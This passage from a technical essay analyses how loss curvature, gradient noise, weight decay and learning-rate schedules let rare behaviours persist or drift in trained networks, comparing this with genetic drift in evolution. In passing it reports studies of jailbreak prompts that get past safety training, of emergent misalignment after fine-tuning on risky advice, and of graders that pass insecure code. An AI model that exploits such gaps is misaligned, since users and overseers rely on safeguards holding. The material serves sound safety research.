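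For a related reason, the loss is nearly flat along directions that change the probability of a rare response to a common input. In the two-response model of the previous section, the curvature of the supervised loss with respect to the log-odds is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the bad response. When q is 0.0001, the curvature is also about 0.0001.

An eigenvalue can therefore be near zero for different reasons. A value of 0.000001 could come from a one-in-a-million input with a curvature of 1, or from a curvature of 0.000001 on every input. Measuring curvature on individual examples can distinguish the two.

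*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to study memorised text. When a model can recite a passage word for word, the loss on that passage tends to be sharply curved, because a small change in the weights can break the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so each direction is flat when the loss is averaged over many passages.

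The researchers estimated average curvature within the weight matrices of a 7-billion-parameter language model and removed the low-curvature components from three layers. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. The model's scores on logical reasoning were 95 to 106 per cent of their original values, but they fell to 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions it had to answer from memory and to 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. Among the factual questions, accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 per cent on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

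The method treats each weight matrix separately, which is a crude approximation if curvature links the layers as strongly as Granziol and Juarev found. Removing the directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 per token, so they were not neutral as a group. Still, the results fit the prediction that rarely used knowledge depends on directions of low average curvature. Rarely triggered harmful behaviour may depend on them too, though the experiment did not test this.

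Developers might also want to remove such directions to compress a model. *HessFormer* (2025) describes clusters of near-zero eigenvalues as opportunities to do this. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that such compression could change behaviour on rare inputs while leaving most benchmark scores intact.

### Four kinds of flat direction

Flat directions differ in what changes along them, and only some can hold harmful behaviour.

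| What changes along the direction | Example | Can it hold harmful behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| No outputs (a symmetry) | Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it | No |
| Outputs on inputs absent from training | How the model relates two subjects that never appeared together | Yes |
| Outputs on rare inputs | The answer to a one-in-a-million question | Yes |
| Outputs on common inputs, in ways the loss barely scores | A security hole in code that passes every test | Yes |

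When a network has symmetries, different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour but different curvature of the loss. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies a positive input by a and the result by b. It multiplies the input by 6 both when a = 2 and b = 3 and when a = 12 and b = 0.5. If the loss is ½(ab − 6)², the one nonzero eigenvalue of its Hessian at these settings is a² + b², which is 13 in the first case and about 144 in the second. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) makes the general point that Hessian statistics depend on the choice of coordinates, while the curvature of the function that the model computes does not. The size of an eigenvalue is therefore an unreliable measure of how freely behaviour can vary.

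**Absent inputs.** Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ and x₂ are equal and the correct answer is 2x₁. Any weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. But on the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the weights (1, 1) give 1 and (3, −1) give 3.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides a larger example, in which small language models were trained on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Some models never saw a statement linking a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models learned a separate map for each group, and the data only weakly constrained how the two maps fitted together. A direction constrained this weakly may be flat only near the model's current parameters. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*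 notes that even predictions on the training data stay approximately constant only for small moves along such a direction.

When a behaviour appears only on rare inputs, training supplies a weak gradient against it. More training, or more examples of those inputs, can correct the behaviour, provided that training on common inputs does not reinforce it.

**Barely scored differences.** A grader that checks only whether code passes its tests gives a passing program the same reward whether or not it has a security hole. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the grader would not check those for security holes either. Such a behaviour may still be easy to find in ordinary use if somebody thinks to look for it.

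A computed eigenvector can mix a harmless symmetry with a dangerous behaviour, because when two directions have the same curvature, any combination of them is an equally valid eigenvector. To find out how a flat direction affects behaviour, researchers have to change the model's parameters along it and examine the outputs.

### Singular learning theory

Curvature does not fully describe how flat a minimum is. The losses w² and w⁴ both have a minimum at w = 0, but w⁴ has no curvature there and rises much more slowly nearby. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures flatness by the volume of nearby parameter space where the loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε raised to a power called the learning coefficient.

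For the loss w², the acceptable values of w lie between −√ε and √ε, so the coefficient is ½. For w⁴ it is ¼, and for an exactly flat direction it is 0. If a model has d parameters and curvature in every direction, its coefficient is d/2. A neural network has many flat directions, which reduce its coefficient below d/2. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate solution.

The theory also describes a trade-off between degeneracy and loss. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the solution that dominates is approximately the one with the lowest value of

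n × (average loss) + (learning coefficient) × ln n

With a million examples, a coefficient lower by 100 offsets an average loss higher by about 0.0014. A behaviour that slightly raises the loss could therefore persist if the solutions that contain it occupy much more of parameter space. This is only a guide to what SGD might do, because SGD is not Bayesian learning.

The coefficient does not identify any behaviour, because a symmetry that changes no output can lower it as much as a direction along which dangerous answers vary. Related measurements called susceptibilities do give some detail about the data. They describe how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) calculates them for individual tokens. Four models with different random seeds developed very similar overall structures, with some differences that the researchers did not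 explain.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

If the loss leaves some behaviour undetermined, repeated training runs should reach similar losses but behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a clear case of this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final classifier and in the order of the training examples. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

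The researchers then tested pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Many copies had apparently learned to answer yes whenever the two sentences used the same words, a shortcut that works well on ordinary examples.

Similar scores do not imply that a flat direction connects the models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later work that found the copies with the shortcut and those without it in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training did not reliably lead to one basin rather than the other, but a model in one could not move to the other without its loss rising.

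In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to a problem they called underspecification: the training data and the loss do not determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that models with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ in their individual predictions and measured biases.

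Separate basins may still be connected by a curved path of low loss. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained some image classifiers on pictures with a small added box, whose position indicated the correct label, and others on pictures without the box. The first group relied on the box and did badly when its position was random, while the second group ignored it. Loss rose along the straight line in parameter space between a model from one group and a model from the other, but the researchers easily found curved paths along which it stayed low. A model could move along such a path and change what it relied on without much effect on the loss.

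Lavie and colleagues describe a broader conjecture that the minima of very large networks form large connected regions of low loss. If so, many behaviours could vary within one region. But training would not necessarily follow a path that researchers construct deliberately. Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on pictures without the box could leave a model still relying on the box.

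### Random seeds in language models

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Different seeds usually produce very similar average results. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models with 300 million parameters varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.008. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pre-training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outliers.

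Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities became similar sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens than for infrequent ones. The link between rarity and flatness predicts this, but rare tokens may also be harder to predict, which could produce the difference by itself.

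Yang and Park found much larger differences after fine-tuning. They pre-trained 278 models on their statements about cities, changing only the seed, and the final losses all fell within a 5 per cent band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

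Models with lower pre-training loss did somewhat better (the correlation was −0.41), but loss was a poor predictor of which models did best. Of the 15 models that scored above 30 per cent, only two were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Models within the 5 per cent band could still have real differences in loss, so the result does not show that they all lay along exactly flat directions.

The cause was how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal representations of a good one, the poor models' accuracy rose to 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to copy its outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the good model and the poor ones chose the same next token about 81 per cent of the time. Models can therefore behave similarly on the training distribution but learn very different things from the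 same later training.

Chang and colleagues found a comparable effect in safety behaviour. They gave 150 language models the same kind of safety training and measured which adversarial prompts got past their refusals. For two models from the same pre-training run, the success rates of individual prompts correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and only slightly further to 0.779 for models from separate runs on different data.

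Even repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware produced a model whose weak points differed almost as much as those of a model with a new seed. Tiny numerical differences in the calculations appear to be enough to cause this. The overall failure rate was less random and depended most on the training data. Separate runs still shared most of their weak points, as the correlation of 0.811 indicates.

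Some harmful behaviour does not vary freely at a given loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for versions that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found none that were clearly better, though the search covered only one model, one dataset and a limited set of schedules. In most of their other experiments, broad harm increased as the training loss fell, so the loss appears to have favoured the harmful behaviour in those cases.

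### What weight decay does along a flat direction

Weight decay, a common addition to training, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. With strength λ, each step multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ, in addition to the usual update. Under SGD, this is equivalent to adding λ to the curvature in every direction, so training pulls the parameters towards a particular position even along an exactly flat direction.

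Weight decay raises the total curvature for an unwanted component that affects only rare inputs from ph to ph + λ. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, typical values for pre-training a language model, weight decay alone shrinks the component to 37 per cent of its size in about 33,000 steps. This time does not depend on p, so weight decay can remove a component long before the gradient from a very rare input would.

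Weight decay favours small parameters, however, and not harmless behaviour. Suppose the component is a safeguard that works properly at a strength of a, and only rare inputs train it. Under SGD it settles at

w = a · ph / (ph + λ)

With p = 0.000001, h = 1 and λ = 0.1, almost none of the safeguard remains. Adam would preserve more of it if the rare input were the only one using that parameter, because Adam enlarges small gradients. If common inputs also depend on the component, the curvature of the loss on those inputs holds it in place, whether its effect on the rare input is good or bad.

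In the model with weights w₁ and w₂, the gradient changes both weights equally, so without weight decay their difference stays at its starting value. A model that starts at (4, 0) ends at (3, −1), while one that starts at zero ends at (1, 1). Lavie and colleagues note that in linear regression, SGD started from zero always finds the solution with the smallest weights. Weight decay moves the model that started at (4, 0) close to (1, 1), which changes its answer on the new input from 3 to about 1. That input is absent from the training data, which contain nothing to show which answer is safer.

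Weight decay moves the parameters along a symmetry without changing the outputs. In the tiny network with ab = 6, it moves a and b towards equal values, because equal values give the smallest sum of squares.

Weight decay may also affect how a model separates rare from shared knowledge. Merullo and colleagues found that image models trained with stronger weight decay typically separated the components that respond to memorised examples more sharply from those that respond to ordinary ones.

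Weight decay has much less time to act during fine-tuning, when developers do much of their safety training. Over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks a component of the weights by only about 0.1 per cent, so a component along a flat direction stays almost where pre-training left it unless the fine-tuning data affect it.

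## Gradient noise as a source of drift

Training barely corrects the movement of a model component along a flat direction, but it keeps causing such movement because the gradient of a random batch differs from the gradient of the whole training distribution. This difference, called gradient noise, can move a component away from its best value, so it can create a rare harmful behaviour as well as delay the removal of one. Drift here means undirected movement, as in biology, rather than the directed part of a movement, as in physics.

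### A pull plus noise

Close to a minimum at w = 0, the slope of the average loss along a direction with curvature H is Hw. If the gradients of single examples vary around this slope with variance C, the average over a batch of B independent examples varies with variance C/B. One step of SGD is then

new w = w − η(Hw + ξ) = (1 − ηH) · w − ηξ

where ξ is the noise, with mean zero and variance C/B. The gradient pulls w towards zero, and the noise moves it at random. If V is the variance of w across many runs, each step changes it to

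new V = (1 − ηH)² · V + η²C/B

The noise adds the same amount at every step, while the pull removes more as V grows. The two balance when

V = ηC / (BH(2 − ηH)) ≈ ηC / (2BH)

The approximation is accurate when ηH is small. For a component that every input corrects, with η = 0.5, H = 1, C = 1 and B = 1,000, the exact variance is 0.00033 and the approximate one is 0.00025. In both cases the typical displacement, the square root of V, is less than 0.02.

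*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2021) derives the exact formula and extends it to many directions and to SGD with momentum. The proof requires the noise to have finite variance, but the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. This is useful for rare inputs, whose noise is far from Gaussian.

Starting from w = 0, the variance of w reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−2ηHt) of its final value after t steps. In a very flat direction, it can take longer than the whole of training to get close to that value. Until then, w follows a random walk, and its variance grows by about η²C/B per step.

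### The temperature of training

In the approximate formula, the learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B, which researchers often call the temperature of SGD. The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution. If the noise has the same variance C in every direction and at every point, long training leaves the model at parameters θ with probability

P(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T), where T = ηC/(2B)

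As in the evolutionary version of this formula, where population size takes the place of 1/T, a higher temperature makes worse states more probable.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, tested whether training depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size rather than on either value alone. They trained one image classifier while cycling the batch size between 128 and 640, and another while cycling the learning rate over a matching fivefold range. The learning curves were similar. They were also similar when both the learning rate and the batch size were multiplied by five. Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as others had proposed, gave a poorer match.

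These experiments support the ratio, but the Boltzmann distribution needs much stronger assumptions. The steps must be small, the noise must be equal in all directions, and training must last long enough to reach equilibrium, which Jastrzębski and colleagues say can take exponentially long. They call these assumptions too restrictive to apply directly to real networks. Lavie and colleagues likewise limit the temperature interpretation to special cases. When the noise differs between directions, SGD still settles into a steady state, but according to work that Balsubramani cites, a quantity other than the training loss then determines the probabilities. The formula for V is safer because it describes one direction at a time and lets C differ between directions.

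### The noise limit

For a component that only a rare input corrects, the curvature is H = ph. The noise has two parts:

C = pg² + σ²

Here g is the typical size of the gradient that the rare input supplies. It does not vanish at the minimum, because rare inputs differ from one another and pull in different directions. The second part, σ², is the noise from all other inputs. Substituting both expressions into the formula for V gives

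V = ηg²/(2Bh) + ησ²/(2Bph)

The exposure frequency p cancels out of the first term. A rarer input corrects the component less often but also disturbs it less often, so its own noise causes the same spread as a common input's would. The second term grows as 1/p, because the disturbance from other inputs stays the same while the correction weakens as p falls.

Suppose that the behaviour on the rare input stays acceptable as long as w is within a distance δ of its best value. The second term reaches δ² when

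p ≈ ησ²/(2Bhδ²)

This is the noise limit. Below it, random updates outweigh the weak gradient however long training lasts. The table uses η = 0.5, h = 1, δ = 1 and B = 1,000. The same learning rate, curvature and batch size gave a time limit of 1 in 50,000 for a run of 100,000 steps.

| Noise from other inputs, σ² | Noise limit | Time limit | Which limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Noise |
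| 0.08 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Both |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 50,000 | Time |

Training time and noise each set a limit on how rare an input can be before training fails, and the limit at the higher frequency is reached first. When σ² = 1, training has enough time to correct a component for a one-in-10,000 input, but noise keeps moving the component by about 1.6, more than the tolerated distance, so longer training would not help. When σ² = 0.0001, noise is harmless for any input frequent enough for the run to learn, and longer training would help with inputs as rare as 1 in 40 million.

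An input that occurs once in a million examples is too rare in both cases for its component to reach its full spread during the run. After 100,000 steps, the component has typically moved by about 5 if σ² = 1 and by about 0.05 if σ² = 0.0001. So strong noise can introduce a new fault even in a run too short to remove an old one.

Changing the learning rate or batch size trades one limit against the other. If training uses D examples in total, it has D/B steps, and the time limit is B/(ηhD). Multiplying this by the noise limit gives

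time limit × noise limit = σ²/(2h²δ²D)

The product of the two limits does not depend on the learning rate η or the batch size B. With a fixed amount of data, a constant learning rate and σ² = 1, the best compromise between the limits makes both about 1 in 14,000. A hundred times more data would lower each limit only tenfold.

### Why noise is usually weak in flat directions

The noise limit depends on σ², and there is good reason to expect σ² to be small in flat directions. Under the logarithmic loss, if a model's probabilities are correct, the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, C, equals the Hessian, H. Any common input that adds noise to a component then also adds curvature that holds it in place. The variance is therefore η/(2B) in every direction, however flat (0.00025 in the example), so the noise limit disappears.

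In practice, the match between noise and curvature is approximate. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) reviews several measurements. In one, the two matched closely in an image network and reasonably well in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In another, they were roughly proportional but not equal. In theory, even small differences between a model's predictions and the labels can break the match.

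The noise variance can match the curvature well overall and still be far from it in the flattest directions. A noise variance of 0.0001 would be negligible compared with curvatures of 1, but it would be a hundred times the curvature in a direction where H is 0.000001.

Reinforcement learning gives a clearer reason to expect a mismatch between noise and curvature. Suppose a component affects which of two equally good phrasings a model uses on common inputs, and also affects its answer to a rare input. In pre-training, the proportion of the two phrasings in the text holds the component in place. In reinforcement learning, a grader that scores both phrasings equally on average does not hold it in place, but random errors in the scores still push it back and forth. The case σ² = 1, with strong noise and no curvature from common inputs, is therefore more plausible for reinforcement learning than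 for pre-training. A penalty for moving away from a reference model restores some of the pull that keeps the component in place, in proportion to the penalty's strength.

### Drawing examples without replacement

The formulas so far treat every batch as an independent sample, but developers often shuffle a dataset and use every example once before repeating any. The batches in one pass then add up to the whole dataset, so their noise sums to zero if the weights change little during the pass. A push in one direction early in the pass makes pushes in the other direction more likely later.

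Kühn and Rosenow calculated the effect on the spread of the weights. If a pass contains M batches and β is the momentum coefficient (the fraction of the previous step that carries over into the next), the behaviour changes at a curvature of

3(1 − β)/(ηM)

Above this value, the pull acts before the noise can cancel, and the usual formula holds. Below it, the noise cancels first, and the variance without momentum is about η²CM/(6B). This does not depend on H, so a flatter direction has a larger spread only if its noise is stronger. If the run in the example made repeated passes through 100,000 examples, M would be 100. Even with σ² = 1, the noise would displace a rare component by only about 0.06, far less than the tolerated distance of 1.

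The theory was tested on a small image classifier with about 137,000 parameters, whose weights were tracked along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature for 20 passes through the data. Below the predicted curvature threshold, the variance fell roughly in proportion to the curvature, as the theory predicts if C is proportional to H. The loss fluctuated 62 per cent less than it would have if the variance had been the same in every direction. The other 132,000 or so directions, which include the flattest, were not measured.

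This protection applies to the loss on the training set. If a language model sees each text only once, every batch is a fresh sample from a much wider distribution, and the noise in the batches relative to that distribution does not cancel. Repeated passes hold the component close to the value that suits the training set, but that value may be wrong if the set contains few or no examples of the rare input.

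### Representations that drift at constant loss

Neuroscientists have observed that the brain activity that represents a smell can change over weeks even though the animal still recognises the smell. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in internal representations that does not tend to reverse and does not affect performance. Artificial networks drift in the same way, and researchers can calculate how fast simple ones drift.

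*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studies a linear network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. The network trains on one random example at a time, with a penalty of strength γ on large weights. Rotating the hidden representations leaves the outputs unchanged if the output weights rotate to match. The solutions therefore form a continuous set with the same expected loss.

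When the network is exactly on the floor, no example pushes it along the valley. But noise keeps knocking the network a little way up the walls, where gradients do have a part that points along the valley. The pull brings the network back to the floor each time, and nothing brings it back to its old position along the floor. For inputs with n independent Gaussian components, the rate at which a representation diffuses is

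D = (1/16) · η³γ⁴/(1 − γ) · (n − 1)(n + 2)

where D is half the mean squared angle of rotation per step. The squared size of a step supplies a factor of η², and the variance of the displacement up the walls supplies the third η. Halving the learning rate therefore makes drift eight times slower per step. Without the weight penalty, γ is zero and drift stops, because the network then reproduces every input perfectly and no example leaves an error to correct.

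Simulations matched the theory closely, but the drift can be extremely slow. For n = 10, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, the formula implies that a representation would take about 220 billion steps to rotate by one radian (57 degrees).

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov then made one stimulus more frequent than the rest. Its representation drifted more slowly, as experiments on the smell-processing part of the brain had found for familiar odours. Using an approximation for many input dimensions, they estimate that the representation of a stimulus that makes up half of all inputs drifts at about 46 per cent of the rate for other stimuli. The noise limit predicts an effect in the same direction, with less displacement for frequent inputs, but the difference in drift rate is modest.

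Inputs irrelevant to a representation can also make it drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, analysed four kinds of simple network trained on data that included features they learned to ignore. In all four, representations of relevant stimuli drifted faster when the ignored features varied more or were more numerous. The variance and number of ignored features therefore play the role of σ² in the noise limit. Pashakhanloo also explains that the drift rate is proportional to η³ when noise acts along the valley floor only after pushing the network up the walls. If noise acts along the floor directly, the rate is proportional to η², so a small learning rate suppresses drift less.

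This drift did not affect performance, because the loss is the same for every rotation, but it shows that gradient noise can move a trained model along a flat direction indefinitely.

### Why movement along a valley is often biased

A valley floor can have the same loss everywhere and still have steeper walls in some places than in others. Noise then pushes the model towards particular parts of the floor. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, use a model with two parameters, x along the floor and y across it:

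L = ½ · λ(x) · y²

Every point with y = 0 has zero loss, and λ(x) is the curvature of the walls at x. The slope of the loss along x is ½λ′y², where λ′ is the rate at which λ changes with x. Noise keeps y² above zero on average, so gradient descent steadily moves x towards places where the walls are less steep.

The size of the push is easiest to calculate for label noise, which means random errors in the target outputs. If these errors have variance s², the gradient noise across the valley has variance λs², and the formula for V gives an average y² of ηs²/(2B). The average movement along the floor in one step is then

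−η²s²λ′/(4B)

*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) credits Guy Blanc, Alex Damian and their colleagues with establishing this dependence on the squared learning rate and the noise variance.

The push can be much stronger than the random movement. Suppose η = 0.5, B = 1,000 and s² = 1, and moving x by 1 lowers the curvature of the walls from 1 to 0.9. Over 100,000 steps, the push moves x by about 0.6, while the random movement, which again depends on η³, is typically about 0.004. A component can therefore shift substantially even where noise follows the Hessian and random displacement is negligible. Repeated runs would shift in the same direction, so a harmful behaviour on the flatter side would appear in most of them.

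The bias can also overcome a small difference in loss. Yang, Tang and Tu gave the valley floor a slight slope, with the lowest loss at x = 0 and the least steep walls at x = 1 and x = −1. Moving from x = 0 to either of those points raised the loss by 0.004 and lowered the curvature from 8 to 7. With weak noise, SGD settled at the lowest loss. When the noise exceeded a threshold, SGD settled at flatter points with a higher loss, and with very strong noise it diverged. If a rare harmful behaviour contributes far less than 0.004 to the loss, even a small effect on the curvature for common inputs could determine whether it survives.

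Ordinary text has something like label noise, because the same words can have many different continuations. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) proves that Adam with label noise favours flatter minima, as SGD does, but by a different measure of flatness.

The direction of the bias is less certain than its existence. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD favours solutions where the gradient varies little between batches, which need not be the flattest. In their account, SGD approximately minimises

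average loss + (η/4) × (average squared size of the batch gradient)

For deep linear networks, the solution that SGD reaches can be derived exactly. When the labels are equally noisy in every output dimension, SGD converges to the flattest of the solutions that fit the data. When some outputs are noisier than others, it converges to a sharper one, with no upper limit on sharpness. Uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions in experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers. In one test, switching to full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, stopped the sharpening.

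Gradient noise can also push a network in one direction because the noise vanishes at certain points. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes earlier findings that gradient noise draws networks towards simpler subnetworks, in which some neurons vanish or duplicate others. In deep linear networks with a weight penalty, SGD can jump to a solution with fewer independent components but cannot jump back, whereas noise of constant strength could reverse the change. A component needed only for rare inputs might disappear permanently in this way, and it could equally be a safeguard or a fault.

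### Exploration and freezing

A network's loss landscape usually has many separate valleys, and training can also move within each one. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated when training settles into one valley. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with SGD, saved copies along the way, and continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise and so takes the copy to the bottom of the valley it is already in. They judged whether two copies had reached the same valley by comparing which test images each copy got wrong.

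Copies from early in training ended in different valleys, and copies from later in training tended to reach flatter ones. Copies taken after a certain point, called the freezing time, all made similar mistakes. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

The researchers repeated this with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, running each combination 20 times from the same starting weights. A higher η/B delayed freezing, with time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. It also produced flatter final solutions and a wider spread between runs. The researchers report further results for an image network trained on CIFAR-10.

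A model with two valleys explains the pattern. Noise is stronger in the steeper valley, so the network escapes from it more easily. As training proceeds, both valleys flatten, which weakens the noise, and the barrier between them grows until the network can no longer cross it. Stronger noise lets the network keep crossing until later in training, when the bias towards the flatter valley is greater.

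Chance and bias therefore affect behaviours that differ between valleys mainly before freezing. After freezing, noise can still move the model within its valley but is unlikely to move it to another. In the digit experiment, the valleys all fitted the training data perfectly but led to different mistakes on new images. The experiments used small networks that saw the same images many times, so the timing may be quite different in a language model that sees most of its data once.

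### What learning-rate decay does to drift

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the loss of a language model as a river valley, with a gently sloping river between steep walls. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the river but makes it bounce between the walls. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing. *AMUSE* (2026) uses the same picture to summarise why a popular schedule works well. That schedule keeps the rate constant for most of training and then lowers it.

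Decaying the learning rate η slows drift sharply, because the variance of the random movement per step is proportional to η² or η³, and the biased movement per step is proportional to η². But the pull towards the minimum is proportional to η, so decay also weakens the correction of displacement that has already built up.

In the example with σ² = 1, the component for a one-in-10,000 input has a typical displacement of 1.6. If the learning rate then drops from 0.5 to 0.005 for a final 10,000 steps, a component that every input corrects settles almost at once, and its variance falls more than a hundredfold. The rare component loses only about 0.5 per cent of its displacement. The average loss improves, but behaviour on the rare input stays close to where drift had taken it. A gradual decline works better because training spends more time at intermediate rates. If the rate falls steadily to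 zero over a run of 100,000 steps, the typical displacement at the end is about 1.0.

Larger batches reduce noise without weakening the pull. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) points out that lowering the learning rate and enlarging the batch reduce the same measure of noise, and compares both to the slow cooling of a metal. For a given number of steps, however, their effects on a rare component differ greatly. If the batch size rises a hundredfold for the last 10,000 steps and the learning rate stays at 0.5, the component loses about 39 per cent of its displacement, compared with 0.5 per cent when the learning rate is lowered instead, but those steps use a hundred times as much data.

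## Where the comparison with evolution holds and where it fails

Batch size and learning rate control the noise in training, much as population size controls drift in evolution. The match is exact only under strict conditions. Otherwise, the differences between training and evolution make rare harmful behaviour more likely to persist in some cases and less likely in others.

### Which quantities correspond

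| Evolution | Training | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size, Ne | Batch size divided by learning rate, B/η | Shared equation, if noise is equal in all directions and training reaches equilibrium |
| Selection coefficient, s | Loss contribution | Shared equation for the final balance, under the same conditions; shared pattern for the speed of change |
| Drift barrier | Noise limit | Shared pattern |
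| Rarely expressed gene | Rare input | Shared equation for the average pressure, if selection is weak |
| Mutational entropy | Volume of parameter space that contains a behaviour | Shared equation, under the same conditions as the first row |
| Mutation | Gradient noise | Only a likeness |

The first two rows rest on the Boltzmann distribution, which Sella and Hirsh (2005) derived for evolution in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*. In the version in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, 2Ne multiplies the logarithm of fitness. In the formula for training, 2B/(ηC) multiplies the negative of the loss, where C is the variance of the gradient between examples. So Ne corresponds to B/(ηC), and a difference in fitness corresponds to a difference in loss.

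For example, suppose η = 0.5, B = 1,000 and C = 1 in every direction. Training then corresponds to a population of 2,000, and a behaviour is nearly neutral if its loss contribution is below about 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If a certain kind of input occurs once in a million inputs, and a fault adds 1 to the loss on half of the inputs of that kind, the fault contributes 0.0000005. At equilibrium, a model without this fault would be 0.2 per cent more probable than a model with it.

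Vanchurin and colleagues question whether Ne alone can play this role in evolution. In their account, the probabilities depend on the product of Ne and a second factor, and Ne can replace that product only while the environment stays the same. Training has a similar problem because C changes with the data and the parameters.

The drift barrier and the noise limit have almost the same form. The drift barrier lies at an advantage of about 1/Ne. At the noise limit, a component at the edge of its tolerated range raises the average loss by ησ²/(4B), which corresponds to 1/(4Ne). But drift affects most genes in a population to a similar degree, whereas gradient noise is often weak in flat directions, and the noise limit may disappear there.

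Rarity reduces the average pressure in the same way for genes in evolution and inputs in training. But training has no equivalent of a single exposure that kills every carrier of a gene.

Mutational entropy has a counterpart in training because a behaviour may occupy more of parameter space than its absence does. In the example above, a fault that raises the loss by 0.0005 would be as common as its absence if it occupied 7.4 times as much of that space. Jastrzębski and colleagues describe the same trade-off between two minima, where a higher temperature makes a minimum's width matter more relative to its depth.

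Mutation and gradient noise are both random but have little else in common. Mutation produces variants that selection then keeps or discards, while gradient noise changes the model directly, and no later step keeps or discards the change.

### Batches in a population

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, built a population model with its own version of random batches. In every generation, each individual encounters one environment at random, so selection acts on a sample of environments instead of their average. If a genotype's fitness has mean f and variance V across environments, the effective population size is approximately

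Ne ≈ N / (1 + V/f²)

Variance in fitness across environments therefore adds to drift, just as variance in gradients across examples adds to noise in training. The formula holds when selection is weak relative to average fitness but strong enough to keep one genotype dominant at a time.

In simulations with 128 individuals and 100 environments, this sampling favoured generalists, whose fitness was lower on average but varied less. The effect was much larger than the 1/N the researchers expected from their equations. It depended on a trade-off between average fitness and consistency, and on several genotypes having nearly equal average fitness.

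If training also penalised variance, the penalty would do little to remove behaviours that fail very rarely, because rare failures add little variance. If a genotype has a fitness of 1 in most environments and 0 in one out of ten, V/f² (the variance in fitness divided by the square of the mean) is 0.11. If its fitness is 0 in only one environment out of a million, V/f² is about 0.000001. Rarity therefore weakens this extra penalty as well as ordinary selection.

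### An evolutionary algorithm that approaches SGD

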